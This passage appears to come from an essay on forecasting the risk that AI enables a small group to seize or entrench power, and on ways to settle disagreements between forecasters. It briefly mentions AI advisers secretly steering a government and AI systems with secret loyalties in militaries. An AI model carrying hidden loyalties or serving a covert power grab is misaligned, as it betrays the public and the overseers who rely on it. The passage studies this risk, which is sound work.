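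The question would still not cover all of the danger. It leaves out China and Russia, where a small group is already in control and entrenchment would have no clear date. It could also miss an executive who secretly steers the government through its AI advisers, unless the judges could change their verdict when new evidence emerged. If nothing happened by 2035, that would be only weak evidence against a 5% estimate.

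Forecasters who still disagree could look for nearer-term events on which they also disagree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they differ. For example, two forecasters who estimate 20% and 2% might also disagree about whether, by 2030, any of the eight countries will require AI systems to be independently tested for secret loyalties before its army deploys them.
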